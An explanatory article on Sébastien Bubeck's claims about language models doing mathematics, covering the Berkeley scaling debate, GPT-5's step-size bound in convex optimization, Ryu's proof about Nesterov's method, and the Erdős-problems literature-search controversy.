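# Sébastien Bubeck's move to OpenAI and claims about language models doing mathematics

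## What did Sébastien Bubeck argue about AI and mathematics after joining OpenAI?

Sébastien Bubeck is a mathematician and computer scientist at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He built his reputation in optimization, the mathematics of finding the best value of a function, and became known to a wider public in 2023 as lead author of a paper that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in OpenAI's model GPT-4. He left Microsoft for OpenAI in October 2024, and has since argued in debates, interviews and social media posts that AI systems like GPT-4 will do research mathematics, proving things nobody yet knows how to prove. He defended the boldest form of that forecast in December 2024, as the motion in a formal debate at Berkeley against Tom McCoy, a linguist at Yale.

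GPT-4 is a language model, a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict the next word. It writes by predicting one word after another. Scaling means improving such a model with more data, more parameters (its adjustable numbers) and more computing power, without a new method. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to work through a problem at length before answering; OpenAI released a preview of one, o1, in September 2024. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, regardless of who or what wrote the proof or whether a human can follow it.

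### From convex optimization to "Sparks"

Bubeck took a doctorate in applied mathematics at Lille and then, according to the dates in Microsoft Research's *Research Activities*, spent a year in Barcelona and three years as an assistant professor at Princeton. During that time he spent an autumn visiting the Simons Institute in Berkeley, which would host the debate eleven years later. Microsoft hired him in 2014. The biography on the Microsoft Research site lists best-paper awards for work on online decision making, convex optimization and adversarial robustness, and a monograph on convex optimization. Convex optimization is the study of how fast an algorithm can reach the bottom of a bowl-shaped function, on which any local low point is the lowest point overall.

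At Microsoft, Bubeck also led the development of Phi, a family of small language models. According to Srinivasaragavan (2024), in *Microsoft VP of AI research leaves to join OpenAI*, the aim was to come close to the large models with far less computing power. Instead of training on raw web pages, Bubeck suggested looking for data "of extremely high quality". This is a slightly odd background for someone about to defend scaling in public, since Phi was a bet that carefully chosen data could make up for a good deal of model size.

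Bubeck became famous for *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper he published with thirteen co-authors in March 2023. Microsoft's researchers had early access to GPT-4, and the group spent some months testing it before publication. They distrusted standard benchmarks, partly because GPT-4 might have seen the answers in training, and preferred unusual requests that nobody was likely to have posted online. In an interview that month on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), Bubeck recalled asking GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams in mathematical papers. The drawing was crude, but it had a horn, a tail and legs in the right places, and Bubeck took it as a sign that the model had the concept of a unicorn.

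Bubeck was much more careful about mathematics than the title of "Sparks" suggests. In the podcast interview, Bubeck said that GPT-4 could solve Olympiad-level problems but also made "elementary school mistakes when adding two numbers", and that it could not plan. Bubeck's favourite demonstration was to give GPT-4 a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 and ask it to change one digit so that the total changed in a specified way. A person would try different digits and compare the results, but GPT-4 picked one more or less at random and said it would work. It then justified the wrong choice, because a language model predicts each new word from all the preceding text, including its own mistakes. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), whose title answers that of "Sparks", pointed out that "Sparks" also has a whole section on failures that come from predicting one word at a time.

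The clearest limit Bubeck saw in GPT-4 was that it could not prove theorems that humans did not already know how to prove. He thought it "plausible", but not certain, that a later model would. The interview includes a thought experiment in which GPT-5 proves the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers, and writes the proof in Lean. The computer confirms every step, but no human understands the ideas. Bubeck left open whether this is what mathematicians wanted.

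Microsoft confirmed Bubeck's departure on 14 October 2024, saying that Bubeck wanted to pursue work "toward developing AGI" (artificial general intelligence). *Microsoft artificial intelligence VP Bubeck to join OpenAI* (Bass, 2024) quotes OpenAI's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft, which was both OpenAI's largest investor and a rival, said it looked forward to working with Bubeck through OpenAI. Most of the Phi team stayed at Microsoft. Nobody announced Bubeck's new role, but in OpenAI's 2026 podcast *What happens now that AI is good at math?*, Bubeck described it as finding out how AI can help mathematics and measuring its progress on hard problems, which meant assessing an employer's products from October 2024 onwards.

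### The motion

The debate took place on 5 December 2024, less than two months after the move, at a Simons Institute workshop called "Unknown Futures of Generalization". Bubeck spoke for the motion and McCoy against it. A discussion followed with the audience and two invited discussants, Pavel Izmailov of Anthropic and Ankur Moitra of MIT, and the journalist Anil Ananthaswamy moderated. The announcement, the Simons Institute's *Debate* (2024), gives the motion in full. It held that "current LLM scaling methodology is sufficient to generate new proof techniques", and specifically the techniques "needed to resolve major open mathematical conjectures such as" P≠NP. (LLM stands for large language model.)

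P≠NP is the conjecture that computers cannot quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. For example, checking a completed large Sudoku grid is easy, but filling one in seems to require a lot of searching. Computer scientists have tried to prove the conjecture since the early 1970s and have shown that several of their standard methods cannot settle it, which is why the phrase "new proof techniques" is significant here.

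Bubeck had to defend three claims: that scaling alone would be enough, that the models would produce new techniques rather than just clever uses of old ones, and that these techniques would be good enough for major conjectures that have defeated specialists for decades. Impressive results could still fall short. A model might settle a hundred minor open problems but no major ones. It might prove a famous conjecture by combining tools that every expert already knew. Or it might produce the required techniques only after its developers had invented a new way to train it, in which case scaling alone would not have been enough.

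The word "current" is also ambiguous. By December 2024 OpenAI had offered o1 for almost three months, and o1 differed from GPT-4 in more than size. Its developers had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to make it reason in steps. Two days before the debate, OpenAI had hosted the mathematician Terence Tao for a conversation about what such models could do for mathematical research. If "scaling methodology" includes reinforcement learning, the motion is much easier to defend than if it means only more text and bigger networks. Bubeck later said the debate had been framed wrongly, for roughly this reason.

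The Simons Institute put a video of the debate between Bubeck and McCoy online, but no transcript or written account of it, including what Izmailov and Moitra added, has come to light. Both debaters had set out their views in papers and interviews, which suggest what each could have argued.

### The case for scaling

In the 2023 interview, Bubeck starts from surprise that training a network to guess the next word could produce intelligence. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI had expected this, Bubeck said, which raises the question of why it worked.

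Bubeck argued by analogy with image recognition. When researchers train a network to tell cats from dogs, its first layers learn to detect edges without being told to, because pictures are made of edges and finding them helps the network make sense of many pictures. On this view, deep learning extracts the hidden structure of whatever data it is trained on. For a huge and varied sample of human writing, which includes recipes, legal opinions, computer code and algebra homework, Bubeck proposed that "the only latent structure that unifies all of this data is intelligence". He called this "kind of a crazy sentence", and a reasonable hypothesis that might take decades to test.

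Bubeck described an experiment, connected with a Microsoft project named LEGO, that gave some evidence that varied training data can help a network reason more generally. Two networks had to solve systems of linear equations. Both trained on the same equations in three variables, but one also trained on all of Wikipedia. The network trained only on equations could solve systems with three variables but failed with four or five, while the one that had also trained on Wikipedia could solve those too. Bubeck said it had not simply looked up the article on linear equations, and thought the varied data had forced it to find more general components of reasoning, which it could then combine to solve the equations.

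Bubeck also pointed to abilities that appear as models grow. In Google's experiments, a model with 8 billion parameters could handle language and a little arithmetic, one with about 60 billion could translate, and one with about 500 billion could explain jokes, though no one had set out to teach it about them. If abilities appear this way, what today's model cannot do is a poor guide to what the next one can do, and that includes proving new theorems.

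Whether any of this amounts to new proof techniques depends largely on whether a new technique is more than a new combination of old components. Bubeck has not claimed to know. In the 2026 podcast, Bubeck said it was still unclear whether recombination "and a little bit of thinking" can extend human knowledge without limit, or whether progress at some point needs a spark of genius that only humans have. Bubeck was claiming much less than the motion, even after eighteen more months of progress.

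A more awkward problem for the proposition is that Bubeck had already argued against part of it. In 2023 Bubeck thought next-word prediction might be a perfectly good way to train a model but a bad way to run one, because the model would need "a slightly different system" while writing in order to plan or to go back and fix a mistake. Bubeck went further on the discovery of new facts, describing "a fundamental limitation" in the way developers then built these models, and suggested a simulator in which a model could run experiments and produce its own data, much as an infant learns by playing with a ball. Someone who proposes such new methods can believe that AI will resolve major conjectures and that scale matters enormously, but should hesitate to say that scaling is enough.

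### The case against

McCoy's argument starts with an approach from biology and cognitive science, which is to understand a system by asking what problem shaped it. Humans crave fat and sugar because their ancestors lived where both were scarce, and the craving serves them poorly where both are plentiful. Language models were trained to predict the next word in Internet text. McCoy and colleagues therefore expected traces of that training, "embers of autoregression", to show in everything the models do. (Autoregression means predicting each item in a sequence from the items before it.) They describe a model working on a mathematical problem as a statistical next-word predictor that someone is using to solve mathematical problems.

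This yields a prediction that one can test. Take a task with exactly one right answer, where probability ought to be irrelevant. A language model should still do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text than when it is an unlikely one. McCoy and colleagues derive this from Bayes' rule. Choosing the output that is most probable given the input amounts to maximising the product

P(input | output) × P(output).

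The left-hand factor measures how well a candidate answer fits the question, and the right-hand factor measures how common the candidate is as text, regardless of the question. If the model had learned the task perfectly, only one candidate would fit, and how common it was wouldn't matter. But because models learn tasks imperfectly, several candidates seem to fit, and the model tends to choose the more common text.

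The best-known test uses a cipher called rot-13, which replaces each letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet. Decoding a message means shifting every letter back, whether the message is sensible or gibberish. McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, made a second set by replacing some of the words with unlikely ones, and made a third by shuffling the word order of the second. They encoded all three sets and asked GPT-4 to decode them. It got 51% of the ordinary sentences right and 13% of the shuffled ones.

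When the team changed one word of an ordinary sentence, so that somebody was building "a bridge of their owl", GPT-4 tended to restore the expected word and wrote "own". With a rarer cipher, which shifts letters by ten places, GPT-4 sometimes produced a famous quotation instead, in one case the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. GPT-4 did worse on rare tasks as well as on rare answers. It could convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, about a third of the time, but it scored zero when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

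GPT-4 did much better than its smaller predecessor, GPT-3.5, on almost every task, but it showed the same pattern. McCoy and colleagues concluded that scaling may improve performance without fully removing the effects of how the models were developed.

By the time of the debate, McCoy also had results for o1. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1 did much better than earlier models but was still more accurate when the correct output was more likely. On the cipher task, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely outputs to 92% for the most likely. On several rare tasks where GPT-4 had done poorly, o1 did as well as on the common versions until the team made the tasks harder. For instance, when every word in a list began with *i*, o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order much more reliably than into reverse order. o1 formed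 acronyms almost perfectly from both first letters (the common version) and second letters (the rare one), but it generated far more tokens, or pieces of words, before answering the rare version.

Neither paper is about research mathematics, but the argument applies to it fairly easily. A new proof technique is, almost by definition, the kind of text that rarely or never occurs in the training data, and proving a great conjecture is about as rare as a task can be. If language models are weakest where both the task and the answer are improbable, then for the motion to be true, they would have to succeed where they are weakest.

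McCoy and colleagues claim that some things are harder for a language model than others, and they explicitly do not claim that the harder things are impossible. McCoy's workshop talk on the day of the debate was just as balanced. In the abstract for *Understanding the abilities of AI systems* (McCoy, 2024), McCoy notes that language models often produce well-formed sentence structures that never appeared in their training data, so they can go beyond what they have read, at least in grammar. To defeat the motion, McCoy needed to show that scaling is not sufficient, and showing that some things are harder for a model does not establish that.

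The o1 figures also support both sides. The model's accuracy still rose with the likelihood of the sentence, but it did nearly as well on the least likely sentences as GPT-4 had done on the most likely ones. The cipher experiments also gave each model only one try per message. In mathematics, a model can make thousands of attempts while a checker such as Lean rejects the failures, so a bias against unlikely text lowers the odds of each attempt but doesn't rule out success. Thousands of attempts won't help if the odds are low enough, and nobody could say in 2024 what the odds were for a technique that nobody had thought of.

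Results on hard mathematics at the time favoured McCoy. Epoch AI, a research group, had given several conventional language models difficult questions unlike those in their training data, and the best of them solved under 2%, Scientific American reported in 2025. According to the same report, o4-mini, one of OpenAI's later reasoning models, was much more capable. All of these numbers are now historical, since they describe GPT-4 as it was in June 2023 and o1 in its first preview, and McCoy and colleagues warned that results for one version might not hold for the next. By the summer of 2026 AI systems were solving problems that had been open for decades, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Those systems may well still be biased towards likely text, but this evidently did not prevent them from solving such problems.

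### The vote, and Bubeck's position afterwards

The audience voted, and the only published figures come from Bubeck's memory. In the OpenAI podcast, about a year and a half later, Bubeck recalled that "I think" "like 80%" of the room had said no at the start and that by the end it was "more like 50-50". If those figures are roughly right, Bubeck persuaded a large part of a sceptical specialist audience in an hour. That is some evidence of how good the advocacy was, but little evidence about P≠NP.

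Bubeck also described the question in weaker terms than the original motion. On the podcast he said the debate was about whether scaling language models "will help us resolve major open problems", leaving out the claim that scaling would be sufficient and the mention of new proof techniques. He added that the sceptics' vote looked "so wrong in hindsight", since models had begun to do research-level mathematics only eight months later. That is reasonable as a response to the weaker question but not to the motion, because a model can do research-level mathematics with familiar techniques and without coming close to resolving a major conjecture.

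Bubeck forecast less in other settings. In March 2025, Bubeck debated Emily Bender, a computational linguist who helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrot" for language models, on whether such models understand anything. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bubeck told the audience that models had gone in a couple of years from high-school mathematics to working on problems that no human can solve alone. Bubeck said that breakthroughs in mathematics might come, but that people would not accept them until they fully grasped what the model had found. The same worry had come up two years earlier about the Riemann hypothesis, and Bubeck now answered it more firmly. Bubeck also said that nobody knew how far AI would go.

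## Did GPT-5 prove a new result in convex optimization?

On 20 August 2025, Bubeck wrote on X that GPT-5 Pro, the strongest version of OpenAI's new model, could prove "new interesting mathematics". He had given it an optimization paper containing a "clean open problem", and the model had improved on the paper's main bound. The proof was correct, but a later version of the same paper had already solved the problem completely.

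### The question

Gradient descent looks for the lowest point of a function f by repeatedly stepping downhill. From the current point xₙ it moves to

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − η∇f(xₙ).

Here ∇f is the gradient (in one dimension, the slope), and the step size η sets how far the algorithm moves. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph. It is L-smooth if its gradient never changes faster than a fixed rate L, the smoothness constant: ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y. Mathematicians have long known that any step size below 2/L guarantees convergence for functions with both properties.

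In *Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?*, Barzilai, Shamir and Zamani (2025) asked whether the optimization curve of a convex function is itself convex. The optimization curve plots the value f(xₙ) against the step number n, with straight lines joining the points. It is convex if no step lowers the function by more than the previous step did, so that the decreases Dₙ = f(xₙ) − f(xₙ₊₁) never grow. A convex curve can't have a plateau followed by a sudden drop, which is useful to anyone deciding when to stop the algorithm. Whether a convex function produces a convex curve depends on the step size.

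The first version of the paper, from March 2025, proved that the curve is always convex for step sizes up to 1/L, and that for every step size between 1.75/L and 2/L there is some function whose curve is not convex. That left the range from 1/L to 1.75/L open. GPT-5 Pro extended the guarantee of convexity to 1.5/L. The second version of the paper extended it to 1.75/L, the exact threshold.

An example shows what goes wrong above the threshold. Let L = 1, and let f(x) be x²/2 for x ≤ 1 and x − 1/2 for x > 1. The slope is x up to x = 1 and 1 beyond it. The starting point is x₀ = −1.8, where f is 1.62.

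| Step size η | x₁ | x₂ | First decrease | Second decrease | Convex over these steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.9 | −0.45 | 1.215 | 0.304 | Yes |
| 1.75 | 1.35 | −0.4 | 0.77 | 0.77 | Yes, just |
| 1.9 | 1.62 | −0.28 | 0.50 | 1.08 | No |

With η = 1.9, the first step crosses the valley and lands only a little lower on the other side. The slope there is 1, so the second step moves back by 1.9 and lands near the bottom, a decrease more than twice as large as the first.

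The same starting point works for every step size above the threshold. Once the first step lands on the straight part, the second decrease minus the first is 0.32(η − 1.75)(14 − η), which is zero at η = 1.75 and positive from there up to 2. Barzilai and colleagues also prove their negative result by showing that the second decrease can be larger than the first. The straight part matters because the curve for a pure quadratic stays convex for step sizes up to 2/L, as Le (2025) points out in *Convexity of Optimization Curves*. For x²/2, each decrease is (1 − η)² times the one before, so the decreases never grow when η is at most 2.

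### GPT-5's proof

The proof is short enough to follow line by line. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), a collection of case studies by OpenAI staff and outside scientists, prints it in full. The proof compares two consecutive decreases. Here gₙ is the gradient at xₙ, and Δ = gₙ₊₁ − gₙ is the change in gradient over one step. ⟨a, b⟩ is the inner product, which in one dimension is ordinary multiplication.

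The first line is a lower bound on the earlier decrease. A convex function lies on or above its tangents, and if it is also L-smooth, it lies above them by at least 1/(2L) times the squared change in gradient. Applied to the tangent at xₙ₊₁, this gives

Dₙ ≥ η⟨gₙ₊₁, gₙ⟩ + (1/(2L))‖Δ‖².

The second line is an upper bound on the next decrease. By convexity alone, a step cannot lower the function by more than the slope at its starting point would predict, so

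Dₙ₊₁ ≤ η‖gₙ₊₁‖².

Subtracting the second line from the first, and writing gₙ₊₁ as gₙ + Δ, gives

Dₙ − Dₙ₊₁ ≥ −η⟨gₙ, Δ⟩ + (1/(2L) − η)‖Δ‖².

It remains to deal with the term −η⟨gₙ, Δ⟩. Smooth convex functions have a standard property called cocoercivity: the inner product of the change in gradient with the displacement is at least 1/L times the squared change in gradient. The displacement here is −ηgₙ, so −η⟨gₙ, Δ⟩ is at least (1/L)‖Δ‖². Therefore

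Dₙ − Dₙ₊₁ ≥ (3/(2L) − η)‖Δ‖².

For step sizes up to 1.5/L, the right-hand side is never negative, so the decreases never grow and the curve is convex. Above 1.5/L, the factor is negative, and the inequality no longer determines whether the curve is convex.

In the worked example at η = 1.5, the lower bound on the first decrease is 1.215, which is exact. The upper bound on the second decrease is also 1.215, so the argument only just works, although the true decrease is 0.304. The upper bound is loose because its derivation uses convexity but ignores smoothness. The human proof of the 1.75/L bound needs what Bubeck and colleagues call a clever weighting of different inequalities, chosen so that certain terms cancel.

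### The August post and the November paper

Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of the paper and asked it to improve the step-size condition in the first theorem without adding assumptions. It produced the new bound after 17 minutes and 35 seconds of reasoning. He then checked the proof and looked through the model's reasoning trace to make sure it had not searched the web, where it could have found the second version. Such a search is also unlikely given the result, because a model that had found the second version would presumably have answered 1.75/L, and GPT-5's argument is closer to the proof in the first version than to the one in the second.

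Bubeck says this was also the first paper he tried. A success picked out of a hundred attempts would be much weaker evidence. Anyone can check the proof, but outsiders have only his word that he tried no other papers first.

The attached paper gave GPT-5 a lot of help. It contained the question, a proof to improve on, and the fact that no bound could exceed 1.75/L. Later tests of this kind are also stricter about what a model might have seen. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a benchmark built from recently solved problems, requires that each problem was solved after the model's training cutoff, but does not treat this as sufficient, and makes closed-book testing its main condition. Bubeck relied instead on a check of the trace afterwards.

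The November paper describes the experiment much more modestly than the August post did. The post offered it as proof that the model could do new mathematics. In November, Bubeck called it a "warm-up" and filed it in a chapter on "independent rediscovery of known results". The goal, on this account, was merely to see whether GPT-5 could get from the first version of the paper to the second. Bubeck had not hidden the second version in August: further down the same thread, Bubeck acknowledged that humans had got there first. But many more people saw the headline claim than the qualification, and the two fit together badly. The November paper has a separate chapter for new results, with four in mathematics, and this one is not among them. (Another chapter covers literature searches, including some on the Erdős problems.)

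It is fair to call GPT-5's result a rediscovery, with two qualifications. First, GPT-5 proved a weaker theorem that follows from the known one, since a guarantee up to 1.75/L includes every step size up to 1.5/L. Bubeck wrote that it "basically went half-way", which slightly understates the result, as it covered two-thirds of the gap. Second, the proof was new. If Bubeck had run the same prompt before the second version of the paper appeared, GPT-5's bound would have been the best known. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that the model could have contributed something new, which is what Bubeck wanted to find out, but he went further and wrote in his post that it had.

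Researchers have since had to draw such distinctions routinely. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of language models in formal mathematics, reports categories used in a public record of AI work on the Erdős problems. One covers results for which nobody has found comparable literature, another covers results whose comparable literature was found afterwards, and a third covers results that built on literature known from the start. GPT-5's bound would belong in the third.

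Bubeck and colleagues add that internal OpenAI models able to think for a few hours have derived the optimal 1.75/L without seeing the first version. This would be a much more impressive rediscovery, but they report it in one sentence, with no proof or transcript, and by then the answer had been public for months.

### How hard was it?

*Mathematical research with GPT-5* (Diez, da Maia and Nourdin, 2025) reports that many non-specialists saw the post as a historic moment, while mathematicians were more reserved. Ernest Ryu, a specialist in convex optimization at the University of California, Los Angeles, judged that an experienced PhD student could have worked out the proof in a few hours. Its main ingredient, the inequality behind the first line, was a theorem by Yurii Nesterov that specialists already knew.

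Bubeck's own estimate in November was similar. He thought it would take some experts hours and most a few days. Neither of them thought the mathematics was deep. GPT-5 was faster, but an expert had to spend time checking its answer.

It also helps to ask how long a problem has been open and who has tried it. The question about optimization curves was only as old as the paper that raised it. Diez and colleagues, probabilists at the University of Luxembourg, make the same point about an experiment that Bubeck's post prompted them to run. A recent theorem had shown that certain random quantities approach the normal distribution, and they asked GPT-5 to work out how fast. They write that this problem was open simply because nobody had investigated it. GPT-5 chose the right tools but made an error that could have invalidated the proof. When asked to check the formula, it gave another wrong explanation,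 and it corrected the mistake only after the mathematicians pointed to the false equation. They ended up with a theorem they had not found in the literature.

### Ryu and Nesterov's method

Two months after assessing Bubeck's example, Ryu used GPT-5 Pro on a problem that experts had tried and failed to solve. It concerned Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, published in 1983, which adds momentum to gradient descent so that each step partly continues the previous one. The guaranteed bound on the error after k steps shrinks like 1/k for gradient descent and like 1/k² for Nesterov's method. But a function can have many lowest points, like a valley with a flat floor, and an algorithm could get ever closer to the floor while drifting along it forever. Gradient descent always settles on one point, but nobody knew whether Nesterov's method does too.

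Jang and Ryu (2025) proved in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method* that the method's iterates converge. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5 helped mathematician Ernest Ryu solve a 40-year-old open problem* (2025) dates the problem to the method's invention. *The Iterates of Nesterov's Accelerated Algorithm Converge in The Critical Regimes* (Boţ, Fadili and Nguyen, 2025) describes it as a conjecture from a decade ago. By either date, the problem had been open far longer than Bubeck's example.

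Ryu began with a continuous version, in which a ball rolls through the landscape with friction that fades over time:

Ẍ + (r/t)Ẋ + ∇f(X) = 0, with r = 3.

Earlier researchers had proved convergence for r above 3 by showing that two integrals over infinite time are finite, but their methods break down at r = 3. The new proof avoids the integrals. For any lowest point z, it uses the energy

E(t) = t²(f(X) − f*) + ½‖tẊ + 2(X − z)‖²,

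where f* is the minimum value. This energy never increases, so it approaches a limit. Now suppose that the ball keeps coming back towards two different lowest points, a and b. Subtract the energy for b from the energy for a, and the terms for height and speed cancel. What remains is a simple equation for h, the squared distance to a minus the squared distance to b:

t·h′ + 2h = H(t),

where H(t) is the difference between the energies. Since H approaches a limit, h must as well. But h is close to −‖a − b‖² whenever the ball is near a, and close to +‖a − b‖² whenever it is near b. Both can be the limit only if a and b are the same point.

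The argument looks easy in hindsight, as Jang and Ryu acknowledge, but they say that Ryu and several others had missed the subtraction in earlier attempts. The work took about twelve hours over three evenings. Roughly 80% of GPT-5's arguments were wrong, and Ryu discarded those, kept the valid facts and decided which ideas to pursue. Jang and Ryu credit ChatGPT with the final argument, whereas OpenAI writes that the model could not assemble a complete proof on its own. OpenAI also says that GPT-5 used existing tools and did not invent new ones, so even this result falls short of the "new proof techniques" in the Berkeley motion.

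Ryu announced the continuous result on 21 October and the one for Nesterov's actual algorithm on 24 October. That same day, Boţ and colleagues sent over their own proof for the algorithm, which built on the first announcement and also covered infinite-dimensional spaces. Going from the continuous result to the algorithm was the easier step, and Jang and Ryu think they could have done it without AI in a day or two.

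After the announcement, the computer scientist James R. Lee supplied a single prompt, and on the third try GPT-5 Pro used it to produce what Jang and Ryu call a complete and correct proof. The prompt gives a substantial hint by suggesting comparing pairs of points to which the ball might keep returning. The proof printed in their appendix has a gap. It assumes that a quantity is bounded below, which is true only if one of the two troublesome integrals is finite, and nobody had shown that for r = 3. The gap is easy to repair with the equation for h. Jang and Ryu had already withdrawn a different claim, about values of r from 1 up to 3, after finding an error they had missed in the model's reasoning. They present this as a warning to experienced researchers.

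Ryu joined OpenAI in January 2026, on leave from the university. OpenAI Academy's *ChatGPT as research partner in mathematical optimization* (2026) places him on the company's synthetic data team, where he works to improve its models' mathematics. He assessed Bubeck's example and did his work on Nesterov's method before he joined the company.

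## What did GPT-5 find about the Erdős problems in October 2025?

In October 2025 GPT-5 found published solutions to ten Erdős problems that a popular website listed as open. Bubeck accurately described the first as a success of literature search. Within a week an OpenAI vice president presented the ten as newly solved, and Bubeck later deleted one post and apologised for the tone of another.

### Erdős and Bloom's list

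Paul Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who wrote more than 1,500 papers. He posed thousands of problems in papers and letters, and often offered a cash prize for a solution. The prizes ranged from $10 to thousands of dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Some of the problems became central to whole fields, while others drew hardly any attention.

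Thomas Bloom, an English mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting the problems in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved. He meant the list for his own use and put it on a website so that he could reach it from anywhere. ChatGPT wrote the site's code. Each problem has its own page showing its status, and visitors have been able to comment since August 2025. By the end of October 2025, the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them as open.

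Bloom's website lists a problem as open if Bloom knows of no published solution, whereas mathematicians normally use the word to mean that nobody knows the answer. A problem listed there as open may already have been solved, because solutions to Erdős problems are often hidden in papers with unhelpful titles. Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, worked for a while as a graduate student on what is now Problem 490, and recommended it to other students as a beautiful problem. He eventually found that "On a problem of P. Erdős", a paper from 1976, had solved it.

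A problem's status can change from open to solved because someone has proved it or found an existing proof in the literature. Bloom changed the status of 111 problems between the start of 2024 and August 2025, in some cases because of proofs that were already years old.

### From "listed as open" to "previously unsolved"

One evening in October 2025, Sawhney was browsing the site and thought Problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. In the past he would have searched Google until he found a reference. This time he gave the problem to ChatGPT. "It just told me there was a reference", he told Howlett (2026) in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*.

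On 11 October, Bubeck wrote on X that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search" and had solved Problem 339 "by realizing that it had actually been solved 20 years ago". The second remark is a joke that only works if the reader understands that the model found an existing solution and proved nothing itself.

Sawhney then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave from Harvard to work at OpenAI, and they ran the same kind of search on the rest of the list. On Friday 17 October, Sellke reported that they had used thousands of GPT-5 queries and "found solutions to 10 Erdős problems that were listed as open". He added that GPT-5 had found significant partial progress on eleven more. The wording is accurate, but to understand it a reader has to know whose list it was and what "open" means there.

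Bubeck shared the news the same day, again describing it as finding solutions, and about 100,000 people viewed his post. Kevin Weil, the vice president in charge of OpenAI's science team, went further, writing that GPT-5 had found solutions to "10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that these and the eleven others had "all been open for decades", according to the version preserved in eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025). The ten problems were listed as open, as Sellke had said, but Weil's claim that they were previously unsolved was false.

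Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found the solutions in papers he hadn't known about. But he also said that its ability to search the literature was "already useful and impressive enough" without anyone describing it as something else (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing", and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote "Hoisted by their own GPTards". Unlike Bloom, both worked for competitors of OpenAI.

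Weil deleted his post. Bubeck deleted the Friday post the next day and said that people had misunderstood it. Bubeck then wrote a much longer reply, regretting the "unnecessary confusion" and going through one of the problems in detail. Bubeck wrote that the excitement was "not about AIs discovering new results on their own" but about tools that help researchers find and connect what others already know. The post of 11 October had been "obviously meant as tongue-in-cheek", Bubeck said, but the moment now called for "a more serious tone".

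Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of OpenAI, did not accept the first of these replies. He wrote in *Erdosgate* that he knew of nobody who believed Bubeck's retreat. He compared the affair to OpenAI's 2019 claim that a robot had "solved" Rubik's cube, which he had also considered misleading.

The posts suggest that Bubeck did not intend to mislead anyone. Six days earlier, he had publicly explained that GPT-5 solved Problem 339 by finding an old paper, which he would hardly have done if he wanted people to believe it had proved ten theorems. Marcus directs his charge at Bubeck, but the plainly false words were Weil's. Still, the misunderstanding was easy to foresee. When mathematicians say they have found a solution to an open problem, they almost always mean that they have proved something, and few of the 100,000 viewers can have known about Bloom's special use of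 "open". The news site The Decoder made a similar criticism, that Bubeck knew what GPT-5 had contributed and still chose an ambiguous phrase. It is also hard to blame outsiders for misunderstanding the phrase when OpenAI's own head of science did too.

It is also odd that Bubeck's concession about tone concerned his 11 October post, which was the clearest of his posts. The Friday post was the one that needed to explain that GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature.

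### What the searches involved

Sawhney and Sellke describe the work in the November 2025 collection by Bubeck and colleagues. For every problem listed as open, they gave GPT-5 a link to the problem's page or a screenshot of it, and told it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress despite the "open" label. They used internal OpenAI tools to run many queries in parallel and to filter the answers with GPT-5. They saw no case in which the model invented a reference, though it sometimes overstated partial progress.

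Ten solutions from a list of roughly 700 problems is a low yield, but each was hard to find by ordinary means. Searching for Bloom's problem numbers doesn't help, because older papers predate them. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper that contains many other problems and is cited by some 700 later works. A person would have had to sort through those works, but GPT-5 Pro found the right one on the first query.

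The answer to Problem 1043 was in a side remark. The problem concerns a polynomial f with leading coefficient 1 and the region of the complex plane where |f(z)| is at most 1. Erdős and two co-authors asked in 1958 whether there is always a line on which the region's projection has length at most 2. For f(z) = z, the region is a disc of radius 1 and its projection onto any line has length exactly 2, so 2 is a natural guess.

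The guess is wrong. In a 1961 paper, Christian Pommerenke applied an approximation theorem to a star-shaped figure from an earlier paper of his, and got a region of the required kind whose shadow is longer than 2.386 on every line. He mentioned this in one sentence between two theorems, then proved that every such region has a shadow shorter than 3.30 on some line. Even the reviewer for MathSciNet, the standard database of mathematics reviews, overlooked the remark. Most of the work was in the earlier paper, which is in German, and GPT-5 translated and explained its proofs so that Sawhney and Sellke could check them.

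Problem 515 was difficult for another reason. The 1984 paper that solves it uses different vocabulary. Erdős asked whether, for any entire complex function f that is not a polynomial, there is a path to infinity along which the integral of |f|^(−λ) is finite for every positive λ. The paper studies integrals of e^(−F), where F is a subharmonic function, and mentions neither Erdős nor his question. But λ log|f| is subharmonic, and substituting it for F turns e^(−F) into |f|^(−λ). One has to check that the paper's definition of "subharmonic" allows for points where f is zero and the logarithm goes to minus infinity. GPT-5 pointed to the passages that settle this.

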